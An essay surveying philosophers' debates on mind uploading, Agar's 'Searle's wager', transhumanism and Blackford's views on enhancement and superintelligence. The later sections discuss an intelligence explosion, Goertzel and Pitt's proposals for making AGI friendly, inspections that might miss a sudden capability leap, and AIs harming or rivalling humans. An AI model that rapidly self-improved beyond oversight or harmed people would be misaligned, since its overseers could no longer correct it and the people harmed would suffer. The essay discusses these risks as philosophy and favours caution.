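*Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater 2021) explains what this solution requires by comparing uploading to faxing. A fax machine sends only information down the telephone line. The original sheet stays behind, and a printer at the other end makes another. Uploading works the same way, so an upload can be Nora only if she is the information and not the thing that stores it. She survives the scan only if she is like a novel rather than a painting. A novelist whose manuscript burns can be content if a copy survives, but a painter whose canvas burns is unlikely to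 be content with a good reproduction.

Goldwater takes no stand on whether people are like that, but argues that Chalmers is not entitled to defend uploading without saying they are. The usual theories of identity, including the one based on memory, don't say it either. They all treat a person as a particular thing, of which there can be only one. *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* readily accepts the consequence and says that uploading needs no soul, just the ordinary distinction between software and hardware. But many computers can run the same software at once, and no copy is the original.

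I doubt that this would reassure Nora much. *Hamlet* survives the loss of any copy, but *Hamlet* doesn't see or feel anything. If Nora is afraid that her experiences will stop, she is afraid for a token, and Walker agrees that the token dies. He thinks the loss can be worth bearing for the sake of what continues. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* raises a related problem. Transhumanists defend uploading by saying that a person is just a psychological or physical pattern. But the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman assumes that personal survival matters, and according to Parfit it matters only if the pattern view is false. Nora could still want a copy for other reasons, for instance because it might bring up her children, without believing that the copy was her.

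### Searle's Wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, sets the metaphysics aside and asks whether accepting an upload that destroys the brain is a sensible bet. His article appeared in the same issue of Blackford's journal as Walker's, and Agar and Walker both thank Blackford in their articles. Agar models his argument on Pascal's wager about belief in God and names it after Searle, who doubts that computers can be conscious. He contrasts Searle with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to upload and become vastly more intelligent.

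| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you, and conscious | Searle is right: the upload has no conscious thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | You live, with such enhancements as a biological brain can take. You miss the greater ones. | You live, with the same enhancements, and escape death. |
| **Upload** | You live longer, free of disease and with a far greater intellect. | You are dead, and an unconscious machine has taken your place. |

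Agar thinks that even someone who is 80 percent sure of Kurzweil's view should refuse to upload, because a 20 percent risk of death is too high. But whether the risk is too high also depends on how much better uploaded life would be. If the life you would have without uploading is worth 1, a successful upload *u* and death 0, then at 80 percent uploading is the better bet when 0.8 × *u* is more than 1, which means *u* has to be more than 1.25. Agar therefore also needs to show that uploaded life would be worth less than 1.25 times the alternative.

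Blackford draws a comparison with lotteries. A one-in-ten chance of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million have the same average payout, but most of us would take the first, because the first million buys most of what we want. Similarly, he says, modest enhancements would let people live long and healthy lives, learn foreign languages easily and play bridge better, and we have few desires that only a vastly greater mind could satisfy. The argument is persuasive when applied to a healthy person with centuries left to live.

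It doesn't apply to Nora, who has almost nothing to lose. Suppose refusing gives her four weeks and a successful upload would give her forty years. If every week counts equally, success is worth about 520 times as much to her as refusing, so a one-in-500 chance would be enough. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some people who are terminally ill, and credits Walker with the point. But he thinks there will be few such people, because he expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the stage at which new treatments add years to our lives faster than we use them up, before anyone learns how to upload a mind. Neither technology exists yet, and he is forecasting which will arrive first. Even if he is right that cases like Nora's will be rare, that doesn't give her a reason to refuse.

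The wager also needs a probability that a conscious upload would be you. Agar's favourable column requires this as well as consciousness, but the doubts he takes from Searle concern only consciousness. Someone who is 80 percent sure that an upload would be conscious, and 50 percent sure that a conscious upload would be her, should put her chance of surviving at 40 percent. Uploaded life would then have to be worth two and a half times the alternative to justify uploading. For a healthy person, doubts about identity strengthen Agar's case against uploading. Nora should still accept unless she thinks her chance of surviving the upload is below one in 500.

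She can't simply wait until the last day, either. Broderick points out that disease may destroy too many brain cells for a scan to work, so an earlier scan may be more reliable. But if the scan is destructive, she would lose more of the life she is sure of by having it earlier.

### Broderick's customers

Broderick says that the answers are "not at all self-evident" and that a person can call the question unsettled without being hostile to uploading. He then says that the question is in a sense moot, because some people are convinced they would survive and will buy the service as soon as it is feasible. People in their original bodies will then live alongside uploaded people, whom he describes as "copies of dead humans".

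This is very likely right as a prediction about the market. Nora would be an eager customer, and Chalmers expects gradual uploading to convince most people that it is a form of survival. But the customers want to go on living. Their willingness to buy doesn't show that they would survive, and Broderick's own phrase suggests that they wouldn't.

Satisfied uploads wouldn't show that people survive uploading. Broderick asks why uploads should regret the decision, since they would share their predecessors' memories and disposition. For the same reason, an upload of a woman named Nora would say "I'm Nora, and it worked" whether or not it was Nora. If it wasn't, Nora would be dead and unable to object. Broderick mentions some exceptions in fiction, such as Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, where uploads tend to kill themselves once they realise that they are the copies.

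Courts would have to take a position as well. Walker imagines a murderer who believes that he survives replication, in a country where the law treats it as death. He kills his enemy and steps into the replicating machine. Legally, he is now dead, and his replica is a new person who has committed no crime. Walker takes this as some reason to treat the replica as the same person. It is certainly a reason to make the replica answer for the crime, but a legislature could do that without deciding whether he is the same person. The law can already make a company responsible for the debts of another company it takes over, even though the two used to be separate.

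Some people already have to make a choice that depends on whether they would survive being uploaded. Anyone with enough money or the right insurance can arrange for a company to freeze their brain after death and, as Chalmers points out, can leave instructions for what should happen to it as technology improves. They could ask future doctors to revive the brain, or to scan it and run the result on a computer. Someone who agrees with Pigliucci should ask for revival and forbid any scan that would destroy the brain.

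## Did Blackford welcome superintelligence and a posthuman future?

Blackford has long welcomed the idea that people might become posthuman, as long as they do it gradually and by choice. He has been much less enthusiastic about superintelligent machines.

### A movement for everyone

In 2006 Blackford was helping to maintain Wikipedia's article on transhumanism, and he thought too much of it covered controversies that had little to do with the movement's central idea. That September he wrote that transhumanists want to use technology to increase people's mental and physical capacities and lengthen their lives. He added that they disagree about which methods are morally acceptable and needn't have much else in common. He said we should all be transhumanists by this definition.

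Blackford counted himself as a transhumanist, but he had "substantial reservations" about several projects that prominent transhumanists supported, including fully conscious AI and uploading. He didn't explain his doubts about those two. He said that we shouldn't create one-of-a-kind persons such as pig-men, who might lead alienated and lonely lives. The first conscious computer could be lonely for the same reason, though he didn't make the connection.

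Blackford's definition is broad enough to include Agar, one of the movement's main critics. Agar approves of enhancements that bring people up to, or close to, the best that humans can do now, and objects only to those that go far beyond it. People could therefore agree with Blackford in 2006 without wanting posthumans.

### The Great Transition

Blackford gives a more demanding definition of transhumanism in "The Great Transition", his chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013). By this definition, transhumanists believe that technology will eventually change people so much that it makes sense to call them posthuman, and that we should welcome this.

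He defends the idea against the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks we should struggle against illness and early death but shouldn't want complete victory, because an immortal's life would not be a life for us. Blackford grants, for the sake of argument, that such a life wouldn't suit us as we are. He replies that an adult's life wouldn't have suited him at four either, but he grew into one. People might become posthuman in the same way, through a series of changes that each made sense to them at the time. In 2021 he stressed a weakness in this comparison, which is that children can see adults around them but nobody has met a posthuman.

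Blackford worried most about dogma. Movements that believed God or History was on their side have often used terrible means, and he thought a young movement that promised heaven on earth could still do the same. Nobody had yet imprisoned or starved anyone in the name of transhumanism, and most of its thinkers were political liberals who wanted people to choose for themselves. He welcomed transhumanism as long as it stayed that way.

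In "A Transhuman Future", an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Blackford calls the transhumanist thesis "plausible, even attractive" if stated generally enough, though he has qualms about who would benefit. He presents the Singularity as one faction's belief, which many other transhumanists reject, and finds something "rather apocalyptic and cultish" in promises of a rapid transition to vastly longer lives and an end to scarcity. He thinks a less sudden change is possible, and compares it with the combined effects of electricity, cars, the contraceptive pill and the Internet. The essay probably dates from 2013 or 2014, since it describes the *Reader* as recent.

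Blackford jokes about superintelligence, hoping that "our new computer overlords" turn out to be friendly. He describes research on "Friendly AI", which aims to build benevolence into the deepest levels of a superintelligent machine, and says it produces interesting discussions between philosophers and cognitive scientists whether or not it succeeds. He is very relaxed about a project whose failure could be disastrous if such machines are possible. In this essay, he worries more about what believers in a glorious future might do than about the machines themselves.

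The title of his 2014 introduction, "Bring on the Machines", sounds far more eager, but in the opening pages he urges caution about predictions and writes of the "threat or promise" of new kinds of intelligence. The last two sections are headed "Contemplating the unimaginable" and "The future is coming", and either heading could introduce a welcome or a warning.

### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good explained in 1965 how superintelligence might arrive suddenly. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than any person would be better at it than we are. It could design one better than itself, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Broderick adds that an AI, unlike a human being, might be able to understand and rewrite its own source code.

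Whether the process explodes depends on how quickly the design work gets harder. In a comment reprinted by More and Vita-More, the economist Robin Hanson imagines an engineer whose task is to make itself 1 percent smarter. Suppose the first improvement takes a week. If every later improvement is equally hard, each takes 1/1.01 as long as the one before, and the total time is

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 weeks.

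An endless series of improvements would be over in less than two years. But if each improvement is 2 percent harder than the last, each takes about 1 percent longer, so progress slows down.

Hanson expects the work to get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. He points out that average IQ scores rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating, and that computers made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law. Max More adds that even a very fast mind would have to wait for experimental results and for the slower people it worked with.

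But Hanson's examples all involve human beings, who may have been what slowed the process. AI systems already take part in AI research, where many experiments run on computers rather than in laboratories. These experiments still take time and computing power, so More's point holds, though less strongly.

In *Intelligence Unbound*, Anissimov sides with Good. He expects sudden leaps and an extraordinary variety of designs, according to Blackford's summary in Blackford and Broderick. The variety could matter as much as the speed, because a method that made one kind of machine safe might fail on another.

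### Making machines friendly

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Joel Pitt, a software developer, wrote the book's chapter on making AI safe. An earlier version, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt 2012), appeared in Blackford's journal. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can deal with intellectual tasks of every kind. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can guarantee that a mind far more capable than ours will be friendly. A mathematical proof would need an exact definition of friendliness, probably big advances in several branches of mathematics, and perhaps an exact description of the physical world in which the machine will act.

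The definition is hard partly because people's values conflict. Goertzel and Pitt imagine Bob Jones, who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply hopes to be a nonviolent person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the term "Friendly AI", proposed giving the machine the values that people would share at their best, which would exclude Bob's wish to kill. Goertzel at first proposed a compact and consistent set of values close to those that humanity actually holds. This set would also exclude the wish, but partly because few people are likely to share it, so the Martians would be less protected if hatred of them became common.

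Goertzel and Pitt can't guarantee a good result, so they try to improve the odds. They would give an AGI the ability to learn about ethics, teach it in stages through extensive contact with people, and design its goals to be stable. They want its first rounds of self-improvement to go fairly slowly, with people closely involved. They also recommend linking AGIs with the worldwide network of people and computers, creating a community of AGIs that support one another, and helping people with opposed views reach agreement. They think ethical theory should develop alongside the software, and that all this work should start soon, before people who care less about ethics have the equipment to rush ahead.

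They favour open-source development, in which anyone can read and copy the code, because outsiders can find mistakes and because they distrust small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. They admit that terrorists could copy the code too. They partly answer this by arguing that terrorists have made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in public, apparently because few of them have the skill to turn it into working technology. But an advanced AI might supply that skill.

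Goertzel and Pitt don't expect governments to stop AGI. Countries would see too much advantage in building it, breaches of a treaty would be hard to detect, and nobody can draw a clear line between ordinary useful software and the beginnings of a general intelligence. But the same competition makes their own advice harder to follow, because a team that slows down to teach its machine ethics may lose to one that doesn't.

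### Masters, slaves and rivals

Broderick asks what we would owe to artificial minds. May we switch them off like any other device, or do they have a right to life and due process? Is it slavery to design them to be obedient? He leaves these questions open.

Blackford had suggested part of an answer in 2006, when he defended human clones and genetically altered children against the charge that they would be "artifacts". He argued that people deserve concern and respect, however they were conceived, because they can suffer and reason and perhaps because they form bonds with one another. He also said that we plainly should not create humanlike beings and then enslave them. By this reasoning, a machine that could suffer and reason would deserve concern and respect even though somebody built it. We would still need to know whether it could suffer, which nobody can currently test.

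The question about obedience is harder. Locking up a machine that wants to leave looks a lot like slavery. But if designers build a machine that sincerely wants to help, as Friendly AI researchers hope to do, obeying may not go against anything it wants. Some people would find that worse, because the designers would also have chosen what it wants.

Broderick also expects rivalry. He counts uploads and people in their original bodies as two species, and AIs built from scratch as a third group. Enhanced living people who plug into a "super-Net", perhaps only some of the time, might be a fourth. Species compete most fiercely with their relatives. We don't usually fight birds and bees for living space, but our ancestors wiped out the other humanlike species whose way of life was close to theirs, and chimpanzees survive only because we let them.

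This analogy suits uploads better than AIs. Relatives compete because they need the same things. Uploads wouldn't need farmland, but they might well want the jobs and property of the people they replaced. Broderick's rule implies that we have less to fear from AIs built from scratch, because they are not our relatives. But such AIs could harm us without seeing us as rivals, just as people have destroyed the homes of many birds without thinking of birds as rivals.

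His chapter in the *Reader*, adapted from a 2005 book, is more optimistic. In it he says the true goal of transhumanism is to defeat ageing and death, and he sees no reason to expect superintelligent people to be less benevolent than we are. He may be right about their feelings, but kind people also compete when resources are scarce.

### Choosing to become someone else

Blackford returned to the subject in 2021 with a book, *At the Dawn of a Great Transition*, and an article. In *Destiny and Desire* (2021), he adopts Agar's distinction between moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to present human limits, and radical enhancement, which goes far beyond them. Agar's examples of those limits include Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and Jeanne Calment's 122-year lifespan. Blackford says that a drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would be a borderline case,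 while an implant that let someone run like a cheetah would clearly be radical.

Agar rejects radical enhancement because he thinks we would lose too much of what human beings value. People who expected to live for many centuries might, for example, lose their attachment to those they now love. Their being happy with the result wouldn't answer this objection, because the change would have altered the values by which they judged it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like this transformative because they teach you something you could not have learned any other way and change your standards for judging them. This raises the question of whether to choose by the values you have now or by those you will have afterwards.

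Some writers appeal to a third standard that applies regardless of what anyone wants. Ted Chu, for instance, argues that humanity's purpose is to create new "cosmic beings" and so advance the evolution of the universe. Blackford doubts that the idea of such a binding purpose is coherent. He sees no reason why people should serve it unless doing so furthers values they already hold.

He concludes that we probably have to choose by our present values. But those values are partly open to change. People have children or join the army knowing that it will alter what they care about, and children want to grow up even though they sense that adults have different priorities. Agar's case would be easy to make if we wanted to keep all our values exactly as they are, but few of us do.

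Agar also argues that human beings should judge by human values, even if posthumans would judge differently. Blackford accepts that some values are very widespread, such as love of one's children and some sympathy for strangers. Beyond those, people disagree a great deal, and many resent human limits, so judging by human values may favour going beyond the human. This is a good reply to a general argument from human values, but it doesn't help much with Agar's particular fear about love and friendship, which are among the values that Blackford agrees most of us share.

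Blackford's own reason for hesitating is that nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so people considering it have no one to ask, whereas a medical student can talk to doctors. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard, he says that radical enhancement would be less like training for a profession than like a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", only with far more risk. He therefore wants moderate enhancement to come first, with "successive stocktakes, decision points, and iterations" along the way.

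A posthuman future still appeals to Blackford. Unlike Agar, he doesn't object to removing many human limits over relatively few generations, and he imagines radically enhanced people living around distant stars. He compares those who work towards this future to the builders of a medieval cathedral.

Small enhancements can add up to a very large one. If each generation extended the longest human lifespan by a tenth, starting from Calment's 122 years, that lifespan would pass 1,000 years at the twenty-third step. Agar defines moderate enhancement by what is "currently possible", so each step could count as moderate when people took it. To rule out the last step, he has to keep using today's humans as the baseline.

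The people who take stock at the twentieth step will also have different values from ours. Blackford accepts this, provided that enhancement does not weaken the sympathy that holds societies together. He warns that if humans and posthumans stopped feeling sympathy for each other, cooperation could break down and there might be civil strife, which is close to Broderick's forecast. But people who had lost some of their sympathy might not notice or mind, so each generation would have to protect it before the next change, while they still cared enough to do so.

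### If the machines don't wait

Blackford's advice is about changing people, which happens slowly, and he doesn't work out how that advice would apply to superintelligent machines. He doesn't appear to have written at length about the AI systems released since 2022, and his next book was about toleration.

Taking stock between steps is useful only if there is time to do it and the results show whether the next step is safe. An intelligence explosion might leave no time. Even at a slower pace, the results could mislead. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that we don't know which change in human brains made our kind of intelligence possible. It might have been language, abstract thought or a mixture of many things. The page argues that nobody can therefore examine a modern AI and tell how close it is to a similar threshold. If so,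 inspectors might find nothing alarming just before a leap. A reassuring inspection would then be weaker evidence of safety, although our ignorance doesn't make a leap likely.

People must also be able to refuse the next step. A person can turn down a drug that extends life, but can't decline to live in a world with superintelligent machines. Blackford sees a similar difficulty with enhancement, because the first societies to adopt it will have no others to learn from. He says that when the risks are this hard to specify, there is little advice to give beyond limiting "the awfulness" of the worst that might happen, judged by our present values.

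That advice applies to AI at least as well as to enhancement, and it favours going slowly before anyone knows which step is dangerous. Goertzel and Pitt come closest to it in asking for slow early self-improvement under close human involvement. For this to work, the leading developers would have to accept the risk of falling behind, or governments would have to make them all slow down together, which Goertzel and Pitt thought unlikely.
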